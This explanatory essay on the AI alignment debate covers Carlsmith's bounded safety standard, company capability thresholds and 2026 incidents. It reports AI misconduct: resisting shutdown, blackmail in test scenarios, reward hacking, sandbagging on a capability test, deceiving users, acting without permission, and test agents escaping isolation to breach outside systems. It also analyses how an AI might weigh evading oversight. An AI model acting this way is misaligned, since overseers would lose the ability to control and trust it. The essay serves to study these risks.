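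In a Turing test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. Whether any AI had passed Yudkowsky's version by October 2026 depends on how strictly we read it. An hour of fluent chat isn't enough, because the questioner could teach the AI a new game and see whether it improves, or return after fifty minutes to something it said in the third minute. Yudkowsky named no judges and no pass mark. A company might also train its chatbot to admit to being a machine, and the chatbot would then fail even if it had every ability needed to pass.

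The two years are over only if some AI met the condition before October 2024, in which case Yudkowsky ought to be shocked. But in his next sentence he said he would be pretty shocked if AI got that far at all before the end of the world. That prediction has no waiting period, so anyone who thinks today's best models meet the condition can already count it against him.

How much it should count depends on probabilities he didn't give. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of Yudkowsky's 2016 picture, and gives the shocking outcome a 5 per cent chance if the picture is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. Seeing that outcome should reduce their confidence in the picture to about 47 per cent. But the picture is mainly about how soon the world would end after AI reaches human level. The book's argument could still hold if events moved more slowly, because it concerns what a superintelligence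 would do once it existed. Barnett could fairly answer that this is another case of keeping the conclusion after an expectation has failed.

### Observations that could divide them

Most of the evidence in the exchange comes from 2025, and each side can explain nearly all of it.

| Observation | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models blackmail or let someone die in invented scenarios | Alien drives become visible in unusual cases | Harmful, but human and rare |
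| A model cheats on coding tasks; another flatters its users | The same | Human too, and signs of a plausible future risk |
| Models behave strangely when users try to trick them | A guide to how a smarter AI would act in new surroundings | Little guide, since nobody need be choosing a superintelligence's inputs to trip it up |
| Newer models follow instructions much better than older ones | Companies can shape behaviour without knowing what produces it | Developers can correct faults from one version to the next |

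The two sides agree on several predictions. Both expect chatbots to be helpful most of the time and to describe themselves as friendly. Both can accept that models too weak to take over won't try. Both also expect models to exploit badly designed rewards, and MIRI can't claim special credit for that prediction. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay points to a bicycle simulation from 1998, before MIRI existed, in which the program rode in circles because it earned a reward for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away.

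Evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favor pessimists or optimists either. Pessimists can point to the models that evaded shutdown in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, but optimists can reply that most of those models largely complied when the researchers told them to allow shutdown. The 2026 incidents in which companies' own AI agents attacked outside systems during evaluations are more serious, but an agent may do that because it pursues its assigned task too persistently, without having any strange goal of its own.

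Carlsmith thinks it would be more telling if a model went rogue for a strange long-term goal of its own. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of this, and he thinks it is worth asking why, given that models already show some of the abilities that scheming requires. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, he says, they have mostly done so to complete a task, to follow goals that humans can recognise, or while playing a recognisable character, though some may have sought power or survival for its own sake. He adds that this pattern could change fast, and that some of the reasoning researchers have recorded from models gives him the creepy impression of an alien mind.

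He also thinks researchers can look for alien motives before anyone builds a superintelligence. An examiner testing early humans could have offered them new options and discovered that they didn't care about passing on their genes as such. Researchers can similarly train an AI to follow instructions in one kind of situation and see what it does in very different ones. The theory of alien drives predicts that the AI's good behaviour will break down in odd ways as the situations become less familiar. If the two sides wrote down beforehand how often they expected this and what would count as odd, the result would favour one of them. The test would work only if the AI wasn't pretending, because an AI could behave well on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested.

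## Carlsmith's case for requiring safety only at the capability an AI has

Even a test that an AI cannot recognise covers only some situations and one level of capability, so people have to decide in which situations and at what capability the AI must behave well. Carlsmith makes the most detailed case for requiring an AI to be safe only at the capability it has and in the settings where people deploy it, rather than with unlimited power.

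Carlsmith developed much of this view as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He has since joined Anthropic, which builds the kind of AI he is discussing. He wrote his November 2025 essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before starting there, though it mentions the upcoming job, and he says he speaks only for himself.

### Arbitrary amounts of power

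Replying to a reader online, Carlsmith says that traditional writing on alignment wrongly assumes that limiting an AI's options is hopeless. Writers who assume this have to demand AIs that choose well in any circumstances, even "given arbitrary amounts of power over their environment". In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024), he says that reading Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had left him with a similar picture, in which success meant learning to build AIs that people would happily give almost unlimited power. He now calls this "the wrong standard to focus on".

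People don't require each other to be safe even if they could do anything. Carlsmith points out that good human behaviour nearly always comes from a mixture of decent motives and limited options. Many personal assistants might harm their employers in some far-fetched situation with a hard enough trade-off, and employers hire them anyway. Under Yudkowsky's bug rule, that potential for harm would be a fault to fix before hiring.

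Carlsmith concedes that if AIs were like prisoners who would kill their guards at the first decent chance, it would be odd to say anyone had solved the alignment problem, however good the locks were.

### A lower bar for success

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), sets two goals for people: to avoid losing control to AIs and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. He defines a rogue AI as one that seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from its computer. People lose control if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet.

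Carlsmith counts only loss of control as failure, and he distinguishes three ways of escaping it. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, perhaps because they get most of the benefits from large numbers of fast AIs that are only slightly smarter than humans. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay in control, but can't safely use the agents' main abilities. They *solve* it if they can also use those abilities safely. He would give up some benefits for safety if necessary.

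He also names five stricter standards that his definition of a solution doesn't include.

| Stricter standard | What it requires | Why he leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely build even the most powerful AI that is physically possible | The first superintelligences can help work that out, and if they can't, humans couldn't have done it either |
| Fully competitive safety | Safe methods keep up with even the most reckless developer | They only have to keep up with the rivals that exist |
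| Permanent safety | People never lose control | It means trying to control the future too tightly |
| Near-term safety | People keep control for roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives | This depends on politics and competition as well as on technique |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection | The main benefits don't depend on it |

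Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem leaves out near-term safety, with the odd result that one company could solve the problem while a rogue AI from a less careful company was already at large. He acknowledges this and concedes that a solution in his sense isn't "enough on its own". But he argues that whoever had solved the problem would at least have safe, superintelligent help with everything that remained.

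His standard is also looser than the bounded standard in that he doesn't state an acceptable probability of failure. According to *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, nobody strictly needs to verify that an AI is safe, let alone prove it, as long as the AI is safe. That makes sense as a definition of success, but a company deciding whether to release a model can't act on a fact it doesn't know, and Carlsmith accepts that verification matters in practice.

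### Corrigible and sovereign AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI people might try to build. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, so people could let it reshape the future without keeping a way to stop it. A corrigible AI has imperfect goals but accepts correction and doesn't seize control. Carlsmith aims for corrigible AI, specifically AI that follows instructions in safe ways.

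Carlsmith grants much of the worry about sovereigns. He accepts that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough may produce a future that is worthless to people, and that present training methods are too imprecise to get such a goal exactly right. But he points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, since power is useful for good goals as well as bad ones. He wants to prevent the takeover itself, even if the AI would use the world well afterwards.

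Carlsmith suspects that corrigible AI also tolerates more error. In his comparison, a program with a slightly odd idea of a cat can still pick out cats in unfamiliar photographs, but small oddities matter much more if it has to produce the most catlike image possible, because that pushes the idea to its extreme. An AI that checks whether an action breaks its instructions is doing something closer to picking out cats.

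He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some cases. Honest people may also disagree about strange cases, and we can still trust them. Writers on alignment have argued that a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future. Carlsmith has not seen a comparable argument that a slightly wrong rule leads an AI to seize power, and he would like to see one.

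Part of such an argument comes from the danger of searching for plans with a flawed way of scoring them. An AI looking for the most profitable plan is unusually likely to pick one that schmonesty allows and honesty forbids, because dishonest plans are often profitable. This makes lies more likely, but it doesn't show that the AI would try to take over.

Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but that they expect the attempt to build it to fail. The difficulties with shutdown buttons are some of the evidence for their pessimism.

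### An AI that keeps the books

Carlsmith describes an AI's motives with four factors:

- **Satisfaction:** how happy the AI is with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- **Inhibition:** how averse it is to what going rogue would involve, such as lying.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it wants to avoid the consequences of trying and failing.
- **Ambition:** how much it wants the power it could gain.

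An AI's behavior also depends on its options. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith assumes that an AI will try to take over only if the attempt looks rational to it, with a realistic chance of success.

Carlsmith gives the example of hiring a contractor called Bob. Each man wants money for himself, but the arrangement works because Carlsmith pays Bob, denies him access to the company bank account, and can rely on the law to discourage theft.

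Suppose an AI takes a similar job, keeping a company's books. Honest work is worth 10 to it. Emptying the account would be worth 100, getting caught would be worth −50, and its dislike of stealing takes 20 off the value of any attempt. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the attempt is worth

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 20 = 150*p* − 70.

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of stealing | Value of honest work | What the AI does |
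|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can make payments alone | 90% | 65 | 10 | steals |
| A person must also sign | 30% | −25 | 10 | works honestly |
| The AI is omnipotent | 100% | 80 | 10 | steals |

The AI's motives are the same in every row. To make an omnipotent AI work honestly, its designers would have to raise its dislike of stealing from 20 to more than 90. If a person must also sign, the AI would work honestly even with no dislike of stealing.

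Carlsmith could say that the company has a usable bookkeeper whom the omnipotence test would reject. Yudkowsky could answer that the company has employed a thief and is relying on a signature. In Yudkowsky's terms, the signature is a fallback measure that the company is using as part of its first line of defence. Carlsmith acknowledges the danger, writing that if Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account without his employer knowing that this was possible.

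### When a small motive is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it would always see some benefit in a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this shows only that the AI would have some ambition. The other three factors might still outweigh that ambition unless taking over the world had effectively no downside for the AI, an assumption he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares make.

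Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made a more general complaint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suspected that people who worry about AI risk treat any nonzero force as "arbitrarily intense". In her view, they assume any feedback loop is as strong as it could be, and they call a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. She thought real outcomes often depend on the finite strength of such forces, though she added that her diagnosis was very possibly unfair.

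In the bookkeeper example, she is right if success is certain, the AI has no dislike of stealing and honest work is worth nothing to it, because any ambition at all is then enough to make it steal. But if a person must also sign, emptying the account would have to be worth more than about 217 to the AI, instead of 100, before it tried. The omnipotence test removes every obstacle except the AI's own reluctance, so it is sensitive to small bad motives but poor at predicting what an AI will do in its present job.

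Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position by doubting superintelligence itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit the power of even a very capable system. They expect people to trust an AI with major decisions only after it proves reliable in minor work, and an AI that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at that stage. An AI that pretended to be reliable might pass, and they regard deception as a further engineering problem.

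Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AIs won't become far more capable than people who have AI to help them, and their argument is reassuring as long as they're right about that. Carlsmith is writing about what to do if AIs do become that capable, so someone who expects superintelligence can't simply adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence.

### The situations an AI will meet

Carlsmith limits the safety requirement to certain situations as well as to the capability an AI has. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he uses "dangerous inputs" to mean contexts in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. He requires good behaviour only on the dangerous inputs the AI will actually receive, and he would accept strange behaviour on them if it wasn't catastrophic. If an AI might behave terribly on an input it will never receive, he doesn't count that as a failure.

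He proposes to achieve this in four steps. First, developers train the AI to follow instructions in situations where it has no chance of going rogue successfully. Second, they make sure it isn't just pretending. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can justifiably predict what it will do on dangerous inputs. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He thinks the first three steps involve deep difficulties and the last may be comparatively simple.

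Carlsmith complains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly shows that an AI's good behaviour will fail on some inputs, and gives too little reason to think it would fail catastrophically on the inputs that matter. He admits that his own earlier report on power-seeking had a similar gap. As he now describes it, the report argued from misbehaviour on *some* inputs to power-seeking on *some* inputs. To draw a conclusion about the inputs an AI will actually receive, he also needed to show how hard it would be to control the AI's goals, abilities and circumstances.

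In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect trouble on the inputs that matter. They say today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would be more intelligent and have more options. If so, developers can't list the situations an AI will face and then make it cleverer, since the cleverer AI will create situations that weren't on the list.

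Carlsmith calls this plausible but avoidable. Developers could raise an AI's capability only while it has no chance of going rogue successfully, then hold the capability fixed, test the AI thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. That way, they would test the same mind they later release. They could also keep training it on real work, checking a random sample that the AI can't tell apart from the rest.

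Sampling works better when a dangerous plan needs more actions. If overseers check one action in a hundred, a plan that takes one action escapes notice 99 per cent of the time, while a plan that takes a hundred separate actions escapes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

### One try or many

If an AI ever gets a real chance to overpower people, there must be a first time, and Yudkowsky and Soares make this central to their case. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they divide AI development into a time before, when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and a time after, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second "on the first try".

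Barnett and colleagues don't see why there should be a sharp line between before and after, because most technologies develop in small steps. People made cars and planes safer by using them, finding faults and fixing them. Barnett and colleagues think the same has happened with language models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In those years OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and patched it, without discovering a solution to alignment.

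They also compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expect people to use that time to notice and correct problems. They make a similar comparison with genetic engineering, which might eventually produce people who could easily defeat everyone else, but only after society had seen many intermediate generations.

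Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement answers the point about slow growth with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. The dragons' growth rate makes little difference, because once they are mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That is a weak objection to an analogy. Their stronger objection is that AIs do exist and that developers have made them safer by correcting them.

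Carlsmith accepts part of the one-try argument. He agrees that if people ever give AIs dangerous inputs, there will be a change from safe inputs to dangerous ones, and that the AIs' behaviour has to carry over from one to the other. He disputes how large the change must be.

### What slow growth solves

Developers can correct faults step by step when the faults are noticeable and do limited harm, and most of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 came from correcting faults of this kind. Slower growth in capability also gives developers more rounds of correction. Suppose that an AI becomes able to overpower people once it is eight times as capable as when it entered the middle range, and that each round of correction takes six months. If capability doubles every two years, the AI spends six years in the middle range, which allows twelve rounds. If capability doubles every four months, the AI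 spends one year there, which allows two rounds.

The Microsoft comparison doesn't show how long the middle range will last. Microsoft has stayed in it for decades partly because it can't copy its staff, and because they are people who can refuse orders, report crimes and resign, and who would themselves suffer from a catastrophe.

Slow growth in ability helps less with an AI that weighs its chances. Suppose the bookkeeper's chance of stealing successfully rises from 10 per cent to 50 per cent in steps of five points. It works honestly at all nine levels, because stealing is always worth less than honest work. At 55 per cent, stealing is worth 12.5 and honest work 10, so it steals. Its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability grew gradually, and nothing in its record would have warned of this.

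However, an AI that acted with a 55 per cent chance of success would fail 45 per cent of the time, and the company would then catch it and learn something. An AI that expected to get stronger might wait for better odds, though waiting is risky if the company may replace it first. An AI with less fear of getting caught would try sooner, and probably fail.

Gradual growth therefore gives people a fair chance of seeing a failed attempt before a successful one. They still have to recognise the attempt and fix the motive behind it. If they punish the bookkeeper for getting caught, they may only make it more averse to failure, and it will then wait until it is surer of success.

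### Knowing the limit before passing it

A bounded standard needs a limit on capability, and it is useful only if people know an AI is approaching that limit before it gets there. In the bookkeeper example, the company would want to know whether the AI can forge the second signature, so it could set up a dummy account and ask the AI to try.

An AI that fails to forge the signature may be unable to do it, or may not have tried. Carlsmith cites an early experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced, did notably worse on a multiplication test after it was given documents stating that a high score would lead to training to remove the ability. It had not been given a goal that would explain this, and it did so even without writing out its reasoning. He calls the results preliminary. But if AIs sometimes hide what they can do, a test result establishes only a minimum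 for their capability, and the bounded standard requires knowing the maximum.

Developers can allow for this with a safety margin. Suppose they think danger begins at a capability of 100 on some scale, and they decide to stop at 50. If each new model is 1.5 times as capable as the last, they might go from 33 to about 50 and stop. But if each is ten times as capable as the last, they could go from 20 to 200 without ever having a model near the limit. The margin works only if no single step can cross it, so the gradual growth Barnett and colleagues describe would help. Testing during training also makes the steps smaller. AI companies now set capability thresholds of roughly this kind.

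A harder problem is that what an AI can do depends partly on what people let it do. Carlsmith points out that people may voluntarily give AIs a great deal of power. An AI can more easily sabotage a laboratory's computer security if it does most of the security work, and more easily threaten people if it runs the police. A company could measure an AI's capability perfectly, find that it hadn't changed in a year, and still be in more danger because people had let the AI do more.

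The danger could also come from many AIs that are each below the limit. Carlsmith doesn't think loss of control requires a single AI or a conspiracy. Humans became the dominant species, he says, without any group of them planning it. Tests of one model at a time would miss this danger. *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* therefore describes the limit as a state of the world in which AIs could take over if they chose to. In that state, people depend on the AIs not wanting to try, or on the attempt failing.

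People can sometimes know a limit in advance if the task is narrow, the AI really tries, and its surroundings stay the same. For an AI's ability to overpower humanity, they can estimate the limit and stay well below it, but they can't find it exactly without taking the risk.

### Help from weaker AIs

Each time AIs become more capable, somebody has to set a new limit and gather new evidence. Carlsmith hopes that AIs will do much of this work. He wants people to focus on making AIs of intermediate capability safe enough to help with alignment research and oversight, and then to use that help to make the next generation safe.

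Jan Leike had proposed something similar in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He suggested that people could align a system just good enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to help align more capable ones. They wouldn't need to find a method that works for AIs of unlimited capability. He thought evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, so he expected people to be able to judge the system's work.

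Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people couldn't check any AI output powerful enough to save the world before relying on it. This objection isn't decisive, because Leike's plan doesn't need the first AI to save the world in one step. But a subtle mistake in the first system's research could pass into the second system, which people would then ask to check a theory that had shaped it.

Carlsmith thinks people could safely get a lot of research from more capable AIs if those AIs followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of late 2025. If a few copies went rogue on unusual inputs, people could use the other copies to deal with them. This works if copies fail independently. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, independent teams of programmers made correlated mistakes, and copies of one model have far more in common than those teams' programs did.

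### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith admits that his argument gets weaker as AIs get stronger. If an AI could take over very easily and by many different methods, he thinks something close to the traditional argument for expecting a takeover begins to apply. Aversion to failure would hardly restrain such an AI, and an inhibition about one method would leave it with plenty of others. For weaker AIs, he says there isn't a very clean argument that they will seek power, but there is a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

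Carlsmith writes that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power over people "seems extremely dangerous". He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work, but he shares their alarm that anyone would have to try it. He adds that such AIs would have to be far more reliable than image classifiers.

Limiting an AI's options may also wrong the AI. Carlsmith says that if AIs have interests that matter morally, his abstract language is describing "cages and chains". He assumes for now that it is good for people at least to know how to prevent AIs from going rogue, and leaves open when they should use that knowledge.

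Carlsmith wants people to have an alternative to trusting alien drives by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence. That alternative could be a way of building AIs that gives more precise control over their motives. He would make searching for an alternative a main task for the first AIs that can safely help with alignment research.

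## Company safety thresholds and the incidents of 2026

If weaker AIs are used to help make stronger ones safe, someone has to decide at each stage whether the next model is safe enough to train and release. Several AI companies have published rules for this decision. The rules are bounded standards, because they define levels of ability and the safeguards required at each level. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its rules, and OpenAI placed a model at the top of one of its scales for the first time.

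### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stricter safeguards. The developer tests each model for a dangerous ability and adds the matching safeguards if the model has reached the threshold. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might filter its answers and guard more closely against theft of the model.

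Anthropic (2023) set out an early scheme of this kind in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It modeled the scheme on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program was at level 1 and the chatbots of 2023 were at level 2. A model would be at level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

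To avoid overshooting a threshold between tests, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better techniques. It aimed to set the warning level at one-sixth of the level it was worried about. Suppose danger begins at 600 units and the warning level is 100. A model tested at 99 would not trigger the warning, and its next test would come at 396, still below 600. If the company tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792.

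This arithmetic depends on the tests detecting the ability. The same document says it is impossible to "truly upper-bound the capabilities" of such models. It also says that a level 4 model might hide its abilities, and that people might struggle to predict what many models could do together.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could add the matching safeguards. Applied to the company as a whole, this resembles the fail-safe reading, since work stops when models leave the range that people have prepared for. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe through reckless AI development. When it announced the policy, Anthropic also said that level 4 might need assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems.

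Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. On 24 February 2026, it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains the general promise to pause, and what remains of that promise depends on what competitors do. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

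| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no rival will soon match it | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

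"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The table leaves out the case of a close rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic said this case had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Models had come near the thresholds, and the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. Governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The company also thought that the safeguards for higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level currently impossible and expects a company would need help from national security agencies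 to reach it.

Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

### Can one company hold back?

Anthropic's main argument is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If the careful ones stop, it argues, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

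Whether a careful company would make the world less safe by stopping depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and its rival has a 3 per cent chance. Together they create a risk of about 4 per cent. If the careful company stops and its rival's risk stays the same, the total falls to 3 per cent. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it pushes the rival's risk above 4 per cent, perhaps because the rival gains customers and money, or because the careful company's safety research had been protecting everyone.

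A critic can also contrast Anthropic's first policy with its third. In 2023 the company said that a model might move down a level if defences against its misuse improved, but not on the grounds that rivals' models were equally dangerous, since that would start a race to the bottom. Under the 2026 policy, a comparison with rivals can help to justify going ahead. The company must then explain the comparison, and its board must approve the decision if the comparison played a major part. The company also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

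Others think a leading company has more room to hold back models than this argument suggests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, published in September 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic had a clear edge with its strongest models and proposed that it release no more models of that class until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. His proposal is similar to the first row of the table, although that row applies only to models that can greatly speed up AI research.

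OpenAI has since taken much the same view as Anthropic about acting alone. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company can meet the challenge by itself, and asks for mandatory national rules. In December the company proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AIs may exceed human abilities, and show at each limit that their safeguards work before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org (2026), notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit or say how to pass the check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi.

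Here a company judged that it could not meet the upper levels of its own bounded standard, at least not alone, so critics' objection that the omnipotence test is unachievable can also apply to bounded standards. Limiting the capability a standard covers makes it easier to meet only if someone can supply the safeguards required at that limit. If a developer may lower the requirements when it can't meet them, meeting them is weaker evidence of safety.

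### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, harmful persuasion and AI self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or can give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model at the Critical level can attack many hardened systems in this way without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

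OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then tried Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws. The final decision still took judgement, because the definition doesn't set a number for "many" systems.

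OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the top level. The company delayed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards, restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other layers of defence, but the example shows why a high average refusal rate is a poor measure of safety against a persistent attacker.

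### Measuring beyond sixteen hours

A developer can't keep a model's capability below a limit without a way to measure it, and the best-known general measure is near the top of its reliable range. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

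A company that set a threshold at a horizon of 40 hours could not learn from METR's present tasks whether a model had crossed it. Tasks that take a day can't distinguish a model that could do a week's work from one that could do a month's. Longer tasks are slow to collect, because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. If a test had only ten tasks of the relevant length and a model completed five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 19 to 81 per cent.

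Biology has a similar problem, which Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". The company says its models now pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

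Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI brought in its strictest security while Astra's level was still in doubt. A developer who does this treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, which in practice moves the bounded standard towards the fail-safe reading. An inadequate test then mostly causes delay, provided the company does hold back.

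Anthropic also found that its uncertainty justified its own precautions but was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to take the same ones.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were taking a test of how well they could attack software, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI gives its products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began to look for answers elsewhere.

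The agents got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and cooperated although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They entered Hugging Face's systems, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, but carried on because they believed that the grading program required further proof. It didn't, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

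OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and assumed that the agents inside it could not reach the internet or one another. It had used its monitoring system on many training runs but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A team at the company noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand its significance. They made repairs and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were online again. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes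 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which leaves out the weeks when the company could have stopped the agents most easily.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Practising cyberattacks is harmless only if the models can reach nothing but practice targets, and these tests were misconfigured in a way that let them reach real systems.

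### Pauses and restarts

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for what it does) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, and restarted it on 28 August under stricter security. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

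In September another OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. About a week later it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that this model deceived users about its actions more than GPT-6 Astra had, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

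OpenAI also changed how quickly people must react. Since August it has aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity, so doubt no longer leads to delay. This protects people only if the agents do nothing disastrous in about an hour, which is the sort of assumption Yudkowsky objected to in his pause-button design. The company says it eventually wants to fully automate shutdown in severe cases.

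### Safety cases before training continues

The Preparedness Framework mainly set out what OpenAI had to do before releasing a model, but the agents involved in the July incidents were still internal. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed rules for training as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

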